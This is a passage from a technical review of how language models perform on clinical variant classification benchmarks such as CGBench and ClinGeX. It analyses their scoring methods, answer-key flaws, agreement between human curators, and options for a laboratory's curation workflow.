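| PP3 | 0.87–0.89 | 0.93–0.95 | 0.56 |
| BS1 | 0.28–0.31 | 0.28–0.31 | 0.02 |
| PS1, answer not given | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PS1, answer given | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.08 |

Excluding PS1 when the answer was supplied, Gemini and GPT-4o did best on BA1, whose 5% limit is in the 2015 guidelines and probably appeared many times in their training data. They did badly on BS1, which has no fixed limit. The answer key gave BS1 to every variant between 0.01% and 5%, but the prompt did not include that range or name a disease from which to calculate a limit. This omission explains the poor results better than the narrow range and shortage of examples that Basharat and colleagues blame, because the range covers a 500-fold difference in frequency and,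 by their own rules, all 20 likely benign variants had BS1. In a real classification, a model would need the panel's specification, or enough facts about the disease to calculate a limit.

The answer key counts PM2 as moderate evidence, five years after ClinGen lowered its strength. It accepts REVEL scores above 0.5 for PP3, but that threshold is in the range where Pejaver and colleagues assign no code. For PS1, it uses matches to the same amino acid change among ClinVar's pathogenic variants, with no stated step to exclude the variant being classified. BIAS-2015 excludes that variant, because otherwise it could be used as evidence for its own classification.

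The classes are even less reliable. Gemini chose the key's class about half the time and Claude 21% of the time, no better than answering "uncertain" for every variant. However, the five codes can't add up to pathogenic under the framework, because PS1, PM2 and PP3 together make only 7 points, yet 20 variants are labeled pathogenic in the key. When given the PS1 answer, GPT-4o called about 80% of these variants likely pathogenic, which counted as an error but was probably closer to the ACMG/AMP rules.

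The models' reasons were scored separately on whether they cited the right number. GPT-4o and Gemini did so more than 95% of the time, and Claude about 42%. Basharat and colleagues describe this as a surface measure. The BS1 results show its limits, because a model can quote a variant's frequency correctly and still use the wrong cut-off.

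## Choosing and checking codes for a whole paper

The tests described so far specify in advance which kind of evidence the model should look for. A curator starts without this information, and a new paper may contain an experiment, a family tree and two patients, or nothing that the framework counts. The curator has to work out which of the panel's codes each finding fits, and then whether the finding is good enough to meet that code.

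Both answers depend on the panel's wording. The gene GAA encodes an enzyme that breaks down glycogen, a stored form of sugar. People who lack the enzyme have Pompe disease, which weakens the muscles. Suppose researchers find normal enzyme activity in a child who has the same variant on both copies of GAA. Under the 2015 text, this laboratory result seems to fall under BS3, because BS2 covers healthy adults. But ClinGen's panel for lysosomal storage disorders gives BS2_Strong for a person of any age who has the variant on both copies and normal GAA activity. Someone who relied on the 2015 text alone would pick the wrong code.

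Queen, Zhang and Zou (2025) include that rule in *CGBench* as an example of the instructions they gave to language models. Their benchmark, from Stanford University, is the main test of both tasks, and the models did poorly. In the basic test, no model matched the curators' code more than 42% of the time.

### How CGBench sets the task

The team collected entries from ClinGen's Evidence Repository in which curators had cited a paper for a code. Software could download the full text of only about 20% of the cited papers, so the team left out the rest.

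In the first task, the model chooses a code. The prompt contains the variant, the disease, the inheritance pattern, the text of one paper, and the panel's codes with their descriptions. In the second task, the model decides whether the paper meets a given code. The prompt has the same details but includes only that code. For this task the team kept only cases where the curators had relied on a single paper.

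| | Choosing a code | Judging a named code |
|---|---|---|
| Cases collected | 239 | 286 |
| Cases scored | 205 | 242 |
| Expert panels | 33 | 39 |
| Different codes in the answer key | 13 | 28 |
| Cases per panel | 1 to 41, median 5 | 1 to 68, median 5 |

Five cases per panel is too few to measure how well a model follows any one panel's rules. Queen and colleagues reply that the panels' rules are much alike, because for 62% of the codes, more than three-quarters of the panels that use the code keep nearly the same wording. But some panels differ more, such as the hearing loss group, which rewrote most of its codes.

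The rules in the prompts are also looser than those a curator uses. Most repository entries don't record which version of a specification the panel used, so the team used the newest version that predated the entry. The prompts for the first task list every basic code, even those a panel marks as not applicable, because panels seemed to have used some of these anyway.

### One case, scored at three levels

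Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent*, give a complete case of this kind from a newer benchmark of their own. The variant is c.79+7A>G in PTEN, a gene in which damaging variants cause a syndrome of benign growths and a higher risk of cancer. It lies seven bases past the end of an exon, in an intron, a stretch that splicing removes. The system received the variant's name, the disease, the dominant inheritance pattern and one article, in which researchers had found no demonstrable effect on splicing. The system had to return the codes, their strengths and a classification.

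The PTEN panel's curators had classified the variant as likely benign on one code, BS3 at full strength, because it was an "intronic variant with RNA, minigene, or other splicing assay demonstrating no splicing impact". A model that followed Brnich and colleagues' general method instead of the panel's rule would look for validation controls, and might reasonably assign only BS3_Supporting.

CGBench scores an answer on its first letter, then on all its letters, then on the whole code. If the PTEN case were in CGBench, these answers would score as follows.

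| Model's answer | Direction (B) | Letters (BS) | Exact code (BS3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BS3 | Right | Right | Right |
| BS3_Supporting | Right | Right | Right |
| BS1 | Right | Right | Wrong |
| BP7 | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| PS3 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

The first two rows score the same because CGBench ignores suffixes when scoring, even though its prompts include modified codes such as BS2_Strong. PM3_Supporting and PM3_Very Strong therefore count as the same answer, although the first is worth 1 point in a classification and the second is worth 8. Queen and colleagues describe the second level as the relative strength of the evidence, but it captures only the default strength that the code's letters indicate. If the curators recorded PS3_Supporting, a model would get credit at this level for any PS code. So neither variant task measures whether a model chose the right strength.

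### Choosing the code

The team tested eight models from 2024 and 2025: OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B and DeepSeek's R1. Of these, o3-mini, o4-mini and R1 are reasoning models, which work in steps before they answer.

Each model answered every case five times. Precision at five is the share of the model's answers that were in the answer key. Recall at five is the share of the key's codes that appeared in those answers. If the key is PS3 and a model answers PS3 four times and PS4 once, its recall is 100% and its precision is 80%.

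| Model | Direction (precision) | Letters (precision) | Exact code (precision) | Exact code (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.78 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| o3-mini | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Llama 4 | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
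| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Random choice | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.18 |

Every model did far better than chance at choosing the exact code, but even the best model was wrong more than half the time. The scores have a standard error of about 0.03, so the differences among the top four are too small to rank them reliably.

Some of the errors are due to the set-up. The models saw no figures, tables or supplementary files, but patients' genotypes are usually in a table, as AutoPM3's developers found for PM3. For some papers, the prompt may not have included the evidence the curator relied on.

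Queen and colleagues also compared the models' answers with each other. Most pairs agreed on 40% to 60% of cases, but the three reasoning models agreed with each other much more often, perhaps because they make the same systematic mistakes. A laboratory that used o3-mini to check o4-mini would probably miss many errors.

### The same test without the paper

To test whether the models were using the papers, the team replaced each article with its PubMed number, and then with the number of a randomly chosen article. The variant, disease and list of codes stayed in the prompt.

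| Precision at five | Full paper | Its PubMed number | A random number |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direction | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.46 |
| Llama 4, direction | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| o4-mini, direction | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4o, exact code | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Llama 4, exact code | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| o4-mini, exact code | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

o4-mini got the direction right more often without the paper than with it. A model may already know whether a variant is pathogenic. It may also lean towards "pathogenic", which pays off if most of the key is pathogenic evidence, as it was in VarLitBench. Either way, the direction score says little about reading, and GPT-4o's lead over the reasoning models on direction is not evidence that it understood the papers better. The exact code is a better measure, since access to the article roughly doubled the scores there or did better than that.

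GPT-4o's precision on direction fell from 0.84 to 0.46 when it was given the wrong PubMed number, so the right number must have helped it. The models could have memorised the answers from ClinGen's pages, which show the variant, the code and the PubMed number together. Queen and colleagues consider this unlikely, partly because the pages don't include the article's text, but a model wouldn't need the text to answer this prompt.

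The team also separately scored the 15 cases that ClinGen published after November 2024, the latest training cut-off among the eight models. GPT-4o's precision on the exact code fell from 0.39 on the older cases to 0.27 on the new ones, and o4-mini's fell from 0.43 to 0.28, while R1's hardly changed. Scores on direction dropped much more. GPT-4o's fell from 0.90 to 0.33, and all eight models scored below 0.5. Memorization of the older cases could explain this, as could a larger share of benign evidence among the new cases, but 15 cases are too few to tell which.

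### Worked examples in the prompt

The team then added worked examples. Each included a variant, its disease and inheritance pattern, the correct code and the curator's explanation, but no article.

| Worked examples | GPT-4o | Llama 4 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.383 | 0.361 | 0.420 |
| 5 | 0.435 | 0.382 | 0.424 |
| 10 | 0.443 | 0.385 | 0.427 |
| 20 | 0.482 | 0.456 | 0.463 |
| 30 | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0.472 |

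These figures are precision on the exact code. With 30 examples, all three models scored about 0.47. Adding the full articles to five examples did not help any of the models more than adding the short versions did, and neither did adding summaries written by a smaller model. GPT-4o's score ranged only from 0.473 to 0.494 across different sets of examples.

The examples show a model how curators reason and which codes come up often. The prompt lists every code but the answer key contains only 13, so a model that learned to favour the common ones would score higher without reading any better. Favouring common codes would also help a laboratory, as long as its own papers have a similar mix of evidence.

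### Judging whether a code is met

In the second task, the curators judged 43% of the scored codes to be met. Five of the eight models marked more than 60% as met, and four of those marked about two-thirds.

| Model | Answered "met" | Met codes recognised | Unmet codes recognised | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66% | 80% | 44% | 0.634 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 67% | 80% | 43% | 0.629 |
| o3-mini | 61% | 75% | 49% | 0.625 |
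| GPT-4o-mini | 51% | 66% | 60% | 0.604 |
| Llama 4 | 68% | 75% | 38% | 0.587 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66% | 72% | 39% | 0.576 |
| o4-mini | 54% | 57% | 48% | 0.509 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 50% | 53% | 51% | 0.486 |
| Always "met" | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0.605 |

Queen and colleagues compare the models with random guessing, which they put at an F1 of 0.5. The last row gives a higher baseline, calculated from the share of met codes. A program that always answered "met" would score 0.605. Only three of the models beat that, and GPT-4o's margin of 0.03 is within the test's standard error.

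F1 also favors models that tend to answer "met", because it doesn't count the unmet codes that a model correctly rejects. GPT-4o-mini had the highest accuracy, at about 62%, but always answering "not met" would have been right 57% of the time.

GPT-4o's rates work out to about 160 answers of "met", of which about 84 were right and 76 wrong. In each wrong answer, the model accepted a code that the curators had considered and rejected. The unmet cases are probably hard, since a curator who cites a paper for an unmet code has usually found the right kind of evidence but it falls short, such as a family with two meioses where the panel requires three. A model that finds a family tree and answers "PP1 is met" has read the paper correctly but did not apply the threshold. In a real classification, these mistakes would tend to push variants towards pathogenic, because they add points to the total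 and most codes count towards pathogenic.

Worked examples helped with choosing a code but made little difference here. GPT-4o reached an F1 of 0.657 with ten examples and fell back to 0.633 with 20. Compared with no examples, R1 scored lower with short ones and slightly higher (0.641) with five that included the full articles. All of these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

### Comparing explanations with the curators'

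A model can choose the right code for the wrong reason. To test for this, Queen and colleagues took cases where a model had chosen the correct code and had a second language model compare the first model's explanation with the curator's. The second model was given both explanations, the variant, the disease and the code, and judged whether the explanations described the same piece of evidence and drew similar conclusions from it. It judged each pair 20 times, with the order of the explanations varied, and they used the majority answer.

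| Model | Agreement, no examples | Agreement, 30 examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.6% | 70.4% |
| Llama 4 | 53.4% | 56.4% |
| o4-mini | 65.7% | 68.3% |

At face value, the results mean that GPT-4o, when given no examples, gave the curator's reason for fewer than half of the codes it got right. It got the code right only about 38% of the time, so fewer than one in five of its answers had both the right code and a matching explanation.

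However, the judge is too lenient for its results to be taken at face value. The team checked it against 40 explanations from GPT-4o and Llama 4 that a medical trainee with experience in clinical genetics had helped to review by hand. The judge accepted every pair that matched, but also 55% of the pairs that did not. Two other versions of the judge, one of which also read the paper, did no better.

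If those error rates held for all the explanations, GPT-4o's 70.4% would mean that only about 34% really matched. The rates can't hold exactly, because a judge that accepts 55% of mismatches could never report agreement below 55%, and this one reported 48.6%. But the errors favour the models, so even when models choose the right code, they probably misread results more often than reported. Some mismatches may be harmless, though, such as when a model cites a different valid finding from the same paper.

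GPT-4o's 22-point gain from the worked examples is the hardest figure to interpret. Queen and colleagues suggest that the examples taught the model to write in the curators' style, which made the judge more likely to report a match. The judge was instructed to ignore differences in wording, but nobody has shown that it followed this instruction.

*Large Language Models for Variant-Centric Functional Evidence Mining* also used a language model as a judge. GPT-4.1 gave summaries by gpt-4o-mini and o4-mini similar ratings, though gpt-4o-mini did much worse on benign experiments. Those errors were too few to affect the overall ratings much, so a laboratory can't rely on such ratings to catch a summary that reverses the direction of the evidence.

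### Strength in the gene task

CGBench's third task does test strength, but for genes instead of variants. ClinGen's gene curators collect experiments that link a gene to a disease. They sort each experiment into one of 13 categories and give it the category's default score, which they can raise or lower. Queen and colleagues tested four models on 336 examples.

The models again reported more evidence than the curators, averaging between 2.3 and 3.4 pieces per example compared with the curators' 1.3. GPT-4o was the most precise, but only about half of its categories matched the curators'. When a category did match, o4-mini agreed with the curators on whether to raise, lower or keep the default score 45% of the time, compared with about 34% for GPT-4o and R1 and 13% for Llama 4. Random guessing among the three options would be right a third of the time. R1 also broke the required output format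 in more than a third of its answers, which would cause problems in an automatic pipeline.

### A newer test with several papers per variant

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published CGBench scores for a 2026 model. The closest newer evidence is the benchmark that the PTEN case comes from. Zheng and colleagues built an agent, ClinGeX, on DeepSeek-V4 and gave it 105 "skills", written procedures for steps such as looking up a REVEL score and converting it into a code. Some of the skills include programs.

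ClinGeX was tested on 79 variants from ClinGen's panels, covering all five classes, whose records had appeared or changed after October 2025. It received the full text of every paper needed to reconstruct the panel's answer, so it could combine evidence in a way that CGBench doesn't allow. This requirement excluded most variants, since only 300 of 2,185 panel records had a complete set of papers available.

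ClinGeX chose the panel's exact class for 71 of the 79 variants (90%). It recovered 82.3% of the panels' codes and gave 84.8% of those the right strength, so it got both the code and its strength right for about 70% of the panels' codes. These figures are far above CGBench's, but the tasks differ, and ClinGeX could look up the frequencies and prediction scores behind codes such as PM2 and PP3.

Two other agents, Biomni and TxAgent, ran on the same model, DeepSeek-V4, and received the same papers, but neither matched the panel's class for more than half of the variants, so the model alone does not explain ClinGeX's result. For example, the panel classified p.Gly124Asp in PIK3CD, a gene in which variants can cause immune deficiency, as likely pathogenic. ClinGeX weighed two laboratory studies against a conflicting software prediction and reached the same class. Biomni and OpenAI's Deep Research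 both answered "pathogenic", one class too high.

The benchmark does not show whether ClinGeX calls too many codes met. Zheng and colleagues counted how many of the panels' codes it found, but not how many extra codes it added, so a system that calls many codes met can score well on that measure.

They did count unsupported codes in a separate trial with 15 genetics professionals, who analysed cases alone, with ClinGeX or with the ordinary DeepSeek chatbot. Working alone, the professionals reached a substantially correct conclusion in only 10 of 45 assessments. With ClinGeX, their rate of unsupported codes was about 10 percentage points lower than when they worked alone and 15 points lower than with the chatbot. The rate was therefore about five points higher with the chatbot than without AI. The trial is too small to be sure of a gap that size, but the direction of the gap is what CGBench's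 results would suggest.

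## Judging a system against curators who disagree

The scores in the earlier sections measure agreement with a curator or an expert panel, whose answer is taken as correct. But curators who work independently often disagree, so a model's score means little unless we know how often two trained people give the same answer.

### How often laboratories agree

*Performance of ACMG/AMP variant interpretation guidelines among nine laboratories* (Amendola, Jarvik and colleagues, 2016) reports an early trial of the 2015 framework. Nine US laboratories classified 99 variants, once by their own methods and once by the framework. All nine classified the same nine variants, and three laboratories classified each of the other 90. The laboratories that classified a variant all chose the same one of the five classes for only 34% of the variants, and agreement was no better with the framework than with their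 own methods.

After emails and conference calls, the laboratories agreed on 70 of the 99 variants. Caleshu and Ashley (2016), in *Taming the genome*, pointed out that only 5% of the variants still had conflicting classifications likely to affect care, where one laboratory called the variant pathogenic or likely pathogenic and another did not. They also suspected that the laboratories might have picked unusually hard variants, which would make the first figure too pessimistic.

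Laboratories disagreed partly because they read the same code differently. Amendola and colleagues listed clarifications, some of which correct plain misreadings.

| Code | Clarification |
|---|---|
| PS1 | The variant under review can't serve as its own "known pathogenic" variant |
| PM2 | Sequencing may miss long insertions and deletions, so their absence from a database proves little |
| PM4 | Covers in-frame changes and lost stop signals, not frameshift or nonsense variants |
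| PP4 | Does not apply to diseases with many genetic causes |
| BS2 | Nobody may have checked the people in a population database for the disease |
| BP2, BP5 | BP2 needs a second variant in the same gene, BP5 one in a different gene |

Laboratories also changed the strength of codes. They lowered the strength of PVS1 four times and of PS3 and BS1 three times each, according to a correction to *Performance of ACMG-AMP Variant-Interpretation Guidelines among Nine Laboratories* (2016). The original article had mistakenly printed PS2 instead of PS3.

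Amendola, Muenzen and colleagues later used a similar design in *Variant Classification Concordance using the ACMG-AMP Variant Interpretation Guidelines* (2020). They gave each of 158 variants that laboratories had already classified to two more laboratories. All three laboratories chose the same class for 54% of the variants, and for 11% the differences could have affected care. "Likely pathogenic" was the least stable label. Another laboratory chose "uncertain" for 63% of the variants submitted as likely pathogenic, compared with 21% of those submitted as pathogenic. The reported 84% agreement after discussion excludes 18 disputed variants that the laboratories did not review. Counting those as unresolved lowers the figure to 75%.

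A model's score against a panel measures agreement between two parties, which is a looser standard than unanimity among three laboratories. When three laboratories are not unanimous, at most one of the three possible pairs agrees, so pairs of laboratories in the 2020 study must have agreed on an average of between 54% and 70% of the variants.

### Why laboratories disagree

Disagreement is rarer in routine work. *Clinical Laboratories Collaborate to Resolve Differences in Variant Interpretations Submitted to ClinVar* (Harrison, Dolinsky and colleagues, 2017) compared 6,169 variants that at least two of four US laboratories had entered in ClinVar. The laboratories gave the same classification for 62.3% of the variants and differed only in confidence, such as pathogenic versus likely pathogenic, for another 26.0%. The remaining 724 variants had conflicting classifications. For 216 of these,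 the conflict was between a pathogenic or likely pathogenic label and a lower one, and the lower label was benign or likely benign for only 12.

The laboratories reassessed 242 of the conflicts, starting with the most serious, and resolved 211 by sharing unpublished patient data and applying their current rules. Of the 92 serious conflicts they resolved, 68 ended as uncertain and 23 as pathogenic or likely pathogenic, so the laboratory that had made the stronger claim usually revised it.

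For 100 of the resolved conflicts, the laboratories recorded what had caused the difference:

- In 36, one laboratory had used older rules and changed its answer when it applied the current ones.
- In 33, one laboratory had data that the other lacked, such as results from relatives.
- In 17, the laboratories already agreed, but one had not updated ClinVar.
- In 14, they had used or weighted public data differently.

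More than half of these conflicts therefore came from outdated entries, and another third came from differences in the evidence available to curators. Neither is a reason to excuse a model's disagreement with a curator when the model has the current rules and the same paper.

The 31 conflicts that remained are more relevant, because by then the laboratories had the same data. Among the 24 serious ones, the codes that only one laboratory applied were most often PP5 (eight variants), PS3 (seven), PM1 (five) and BS1 (four). BS1 also accounted for four of the other seven. ClinGen has since withdrawn PP5, but software still does badly on BS1 and the strength of PS3, so people and programs seem to have trouble with the same codes.

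Curators also disagree because of habit and training. *Is 'likely pathogenic' really 90% likely?* cites a survey in which 62 of 64 laboratories said that their approach was consistent with the ACMG/AMP criteria, but only 36% used them exactly as written. *An Initial Survey of the Performances of Exome Variant Analysis* describes a test of 53 Chinese laboratories on data from five patients. Most found the relevant variants, but many misapplied the codes. After training, the laboratories were more consistent on five new cases. Untrained curators are therefore a low standard for judging a model.

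### Panels that differ from their own rules

Testers usually score systems against expert panels' answers, but panels differ too. Kanavy and colleagues compared how the first six panels to publish their rules treated experimental evidence. The panel for CDH1, a gene linked to stomach cancer, accepted splicing tests but no existing test of the protein. The MYH7 panel accepted only tests in mammals bred with the variant, while the PTEN panel approved seven classes of assay. In their pilot classifications, the MYH7 panel used PS3 for 4 of 60 variants, and the panel for PAH, the phenylketonuria gene, used PS3 or BS3 for 31 of 85.

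Panels did not always follow their own requirements. The hearing loss panel asked for a negative control, but 7 of the 31 experiments it cited had none. Under its rules for the gene BRAF, the RASopathy panel accepted increased enzyme activity as evidence, but it also applied PS3 to a variant that reduced activity.

The PAH panel's classifications are the least suited to a test that uses one paper at a time. The panel applied PS3 when a variant left the enzyme with no more than half its normal activity. Eighteen of the variants that received the code had more than one published measurement, and for at least nine of them, some measurement was 50% or higher. For p.Ala403Val, published values ran from 32% to 100% of normal, and the panel relied on a value of 43%. If a model read the paper reporting 100% and declined to apply PS3, its answer would be correct for that paper but marked wrong because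 the panel had applied the code.

### Curators with identical evidence

In the pilot of the draft SVC v4.0 standards, Biesecker and colleagues gave curators the same disease mechanism, prevalence and penetrance estimates, and clinical data for each of 30 variants. Each variant received about 26 classifications. When the researchers merged the five classes into three (pathogenic or likely pathogenic, uncertain, and benign or likely benign), 28 of the 30 variants had more than 90% agreement among curators.

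By a rough calculation from the pilot's published counts, two curators drawn at random would have agreed on which of the five classes to assign for about 87% of the variants. Three would have been unanimous on about 80%, compared with 54% in the 2020 study and 34% in the 2016 study. Identical evidence probably explains much of the gain, but the pilot also had different variants, new rules and flow diagrams, so the size of its effect is unknown.

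Agreement was lowest for large in-frame deletions, which remove a run of amino acids but leave the rest of the sequence intact. The curator has to judge how much the missing piece matters. For one deletion with an expected score of 7 points, 16 of 26 curators reached likely pathogenic and ten stopped at uncertain. It was the only variant on which fewer than 80% agreed even with only three classes. A two-exon deletion caused a similar split at an earlier stage of the pilot, when Biesecker and colleagues gave curators 20 variants. The curators disagreed about whether harmful missense variants in the region showed that it was critical, and about how much weight to give patients with the variant when it was more common than expected.

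The pilot's curators were given the evidence, which removed most of the work that the earlier sections describe. They did not have to search for papers, recognise a variant under an old name, spot a patient reported in two papers, or look for an assay's controls in a supplement. They only had to apply the rules. The 87% is therefore a fair benchmark for a model that receives the same file, but too high for one that has to read the articles. None of these studies measured how often two curators agree when they code the same article independently, which would be the right figure to compare with a CGBench score.

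### Building an answer key

Expert panels' public records make a cheap answer key, but a tester has to deal with four defects in them.

Leaked labels are the best-known problem. Genoox (2022), which develops classification software, describes a "time-capsule" test in which its program had to classify variants that entered ClinVar after a cut-off date. For a language model, that date has to fall after the end of its training data. Such cases are scarce (CGBench had 15 and ClinGeX's developers found 79), and each new model with later training data leaves fewer. Even then, labels can leak, because a panel's verdict may be new while the papers that call the variant pathogenic are twenty years old and were in the training data. The tester should therefore run every case again with the paper withheld, as CGBench's developers did for three models, and credit the model only with the improvement that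 comes from having the paper.

Fresh labels avoid the problem but take a long time to produce. Harrison and colleagues estimated that reassessing one variant took each laboratory one to two hours. At that rate, two curators labeling the same 200 variants would need 400 to 800 hours in total.

A panel may also base a code on several papers when the model receives only one. The tester can use only codes that rest on one paper, or supply every paper, but both choices shrink the test set and favour well-documented variants. Labelling each paper with what it contributes, such as 0.5 or 1 proband points, avoids this, and a short program can add up the points.

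When a panel's record lacks a code, the panel may have considered the evidence and rejected it, or never evaluated it. Records often did not distinguish the two, so Kanavy and colleagues asked panels to note which had happened. The hearing loss panel, for example, counts mouse models as its strongest kind of experiment, but it did not cite the published mouse models for two of its pilot variants. If a language model found one of those papers and answered PS3, its answer would be marked wrong, though the panel may have missed the paper. A fair test needs the kind of blind review that the developers of Microsoft's Evidence Aggregator arranged, and that review should also cover a sample of the answers on which the model and the panel agree.

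Finally, answer keys go out of date. Kanavy and colleagues mention a variant in the deafness gene SLC26A4 that the panel called pathogenic in its published pilot and later lowered to likely pathogenic. Draft rules change faster; according to *All v4 Pilot Calculator UI News* (2025), ClinGen changed the evidence codes in its pilot software at least twice between April and August 2025. The prompt should contain the version of the rules that the curators used, even if a newer one exists, unless curators recode the cases under the newer version.

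### Scoring errors in points

Counting right and wrong codes treats all mistakes alike. In the invented example below, a model makes one mistake on each of five variants.

| Variant | Curators' total | Model's mistake | Model's total | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, likely pathogenic | Adds PS3_Supporting for an RNA result that PVS1 already covers | 10, pathogenic | +1 |
| B | 4, uncertain | PM3_Strong instead of PM3 | 6, likely pathogenic | +2 |
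| C | 7, likely pathogenic | Misses PP1_Moderate | 5, uncertain | −2 |
| D | 13, pathogenic | PM3_Very Strong instead of PM3_Strong | 17, pathogenic | +4 |
| E | −5, likely benign | Misses BP4 | −4, likely benign | +1 |

A test that ignored strength, as CGBench does, would mark B and D as correct. The errors average 2 points in size and +1.2 with their signs kept, so this model leans towards pathogenic. The largest error, D, does not change the variant's class. B and C are half as large, but they cross the 6-point line above which clinicians may act. B could lead a family to rely on a harmless variant, and C could leave a real cause unused. A also changes the class, but clinics treat the two classes much alike.

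If the test covers one paper at a time, the tester doesn't know the other evidence on the variant, but can still publish how often the model was off by each number of points. A laboratory can then work out how many of its own variants are close enough to a cut-off that such errors could change their classification.

Mitev (2026), in *A methodological framework for real-world performance studies of clinical variant classification platforms*, grades differences between whole classifications in a way that separates the cases in the table. A difference like A's counts as clinical agreement, and one like B's or C's counts as partial agreement. Only pathogenic against benign counts as discordant. A fifth grade covers variants that never reached the software, and Mitev reports scores both with and without them. Tests of language models should likewise report scores with and without the papers in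 which the model fails to find the variant. On VarLitBench, o4-mini's accuracy differs greatly between the two ways of counting.

### What 200 cases can show

Most tests on whole papers have used about 200 cases or fewer, so their results have wide margins of error from chance alone, even if every label is correct.

| Result in 200 cases | Range in which the true rate plausibly lies (95% interval) |
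|---|---|
| 100 correct (50%) | 43% to 57% |
| 180 correct (90%) | 85% to 93% |
| 10 errors that change care (5%) | 3% to 9% |
| No errors that change care | 0% to 2% |

The last row matters most for safety. A model that made no dangerous mistakes in 200 cases might still make one in every 50 or 60 cases, and a busy laboratory would then see such a mistake within weeks.

Results for single codes are much less precise. If 200 cases cover 13 codes evenly, each code has about 15. Twelve right out of 15 is 80%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 55% to 93%. Comparing two models also takes more cases than most benchmarks have. An 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 85% and 90% accuracy requires about 680 cases for each model, or perhaps 300 to 470 if both models read the same cases, depending on how often only one of them is right.

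All these figures hold only if the cases are independent. Twenty variants from one paper share a table layout, and forty from one panel share a set of rules. A model may handle that layout or those rules well or badly throughout, so the real margins are wider. The tester can allow for this by computing the interval with papers or genes as the units instead of single cases.

Averaging five independent runs would cut the spread between GPT-4 Turbo's runs, described above, from 5 percentage points to about 2. It would not narrow the ranges in the table, because the test would still cover only 200 papers. The tester should also report how many cases received the same answer in every run, since a laboratory will normally see only one answer, and should repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model.

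### Is it enough to match the curators?

Some developers argue that nobody should expect software to agree with curators more often than curators agree with each other. Mitev, whose company makes a classification platform, says that qualified laboratories disagree with each other 25% to 35% of the time, so a platform that differs from one laboratory in 30% of cases does not necessarily have a 30% error rate. Mitev therefore treats a single laboratory's answer only as a comparison and gives expert panels' classifications the most weight as a reference.

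The principle is sound, but the number is doubtful. Mitev cites the 2016 study as finding 66% agreement, but 66% is the share of variants on which its laboratories did not all agree. Human agreement can be 34%, 54%, 87% or 88%, depending on the study and the measure, so a developer can pick a figure that its product beats. Some are very easy to beat. In the 2020 study, 96 of the 158 variants were submitted as "uncertain", so a program that always answered "uncertain" would have matched the submitting laboratory on 61% of them, which is within the range of agreement between two human laboratories.

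Agreement is also a poor measure of correctness. Caleshu and Ashley wrote that laboratories should aim for correct, lasting classifications as well as agreement. In Harrison and colleagues' project, most of the serious conflicts ended with a laboratory withdrawing a pathogenic label. There may have been similar mistakes among the variants on which the laboratories had agreed from the start, but nobody reassessed them.

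The more serious objection is that laboratories relying on the same model would share its mistakes. Suppose three laboratories each misclassify 10% of a group of variants, and their mistakes are independent. When one is wrong, the other two are both wrong only 1% of the time, so 99% of its mistakes show up in ClinVar as a conflict, which is how the four laboratories in Harrison's project found their mistakes. Now suppose all three accept the answers of one model that is also wrong 10% of the time. Each laboratory is as accurate as before, but none of the mistakes causes a conflict. ClinVar would even rate the misclassified entries higher, because several submitters agree.

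Human mistakes are not independent either, since curators rely on much of the same literature, data and software. Many variants already lack a second opinion. Of the 49,734 variants that the four laboratories had submitted, 88% had a submission from only one of them. A shared mistake can also be corrected everywhere at once when someone finds it. So the objection is one of degree, and it would weaken if tests showed that models' mistakes overlap no more than curators' do. The limited evidence, from CGBench's reasoning models, suggests that they overlap more.

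A test can measure how often two models are wrong on the same cases. If each gets 20% of cases wrong independently, both will be wrong on about 4%, and a much higher figure means that one is a poor check on the other. The tester can calculate the same figure for two curators who code the cases blind, then compare people and models on both how often they are wrong and how often they are wrong together.

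Mitev's framework has a rule that would catch some shared mistakes. If the same gap in the software causes disagreements across three or more separate groups of patients, the developer must record it as a defect, even if each case looked defensible alone. The rule is untested because Mitev applied the framework to only 97 cases from one platform and exempted them from the rule. The framework also gives six possible explanations for a disagreement and lets people who may have a stake in the result decide which one applies. Only one of the six counts as a defect in the classifier, and Mitev acknowledges the conflict of interest. An outside curator who did not know which answer came from the software would be a better judge.

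## Using a model in a curation workflow

A laboratory that has measured a model's errors still has to decide how much of the work to give it. Help would be useful because a hard variant takes about 80 minutes, according to Murugan, and because Laurent, Guillen Sacoto and colleagues, in *Perspectives on the Current and Future State of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), expect the number of patients who could benefit from sequencing to grow faster than the geneticist workforce. The table lists four jobs a model can do, starting with the one that leaves the most to the curator.

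| What the model does | What the curator still does | Error that matters most | Check that would catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks papers or variants for review | Reads them and does all the coding | A relevant paper or variant lands below the point where the curator stops | Read a random sample from below that point |
| Extracts evidence, with quotations | Chooses codes and strengths | A proband who is not in the paper, or who has a different variant | Software searches the article for the quoted words, and the curator opens the table or page |
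| Proposes codes | Accepts, changes or rejects each one | A strength that is too high | The curator works out the strength before seeing the model's |
| Assigns codes without review | Nothing, unless someone questions the result | Any error that takes a variant across a cut-off | Curators recode a random sample blind, along with every variant close to a cut-off |

### Ranking papers and variants

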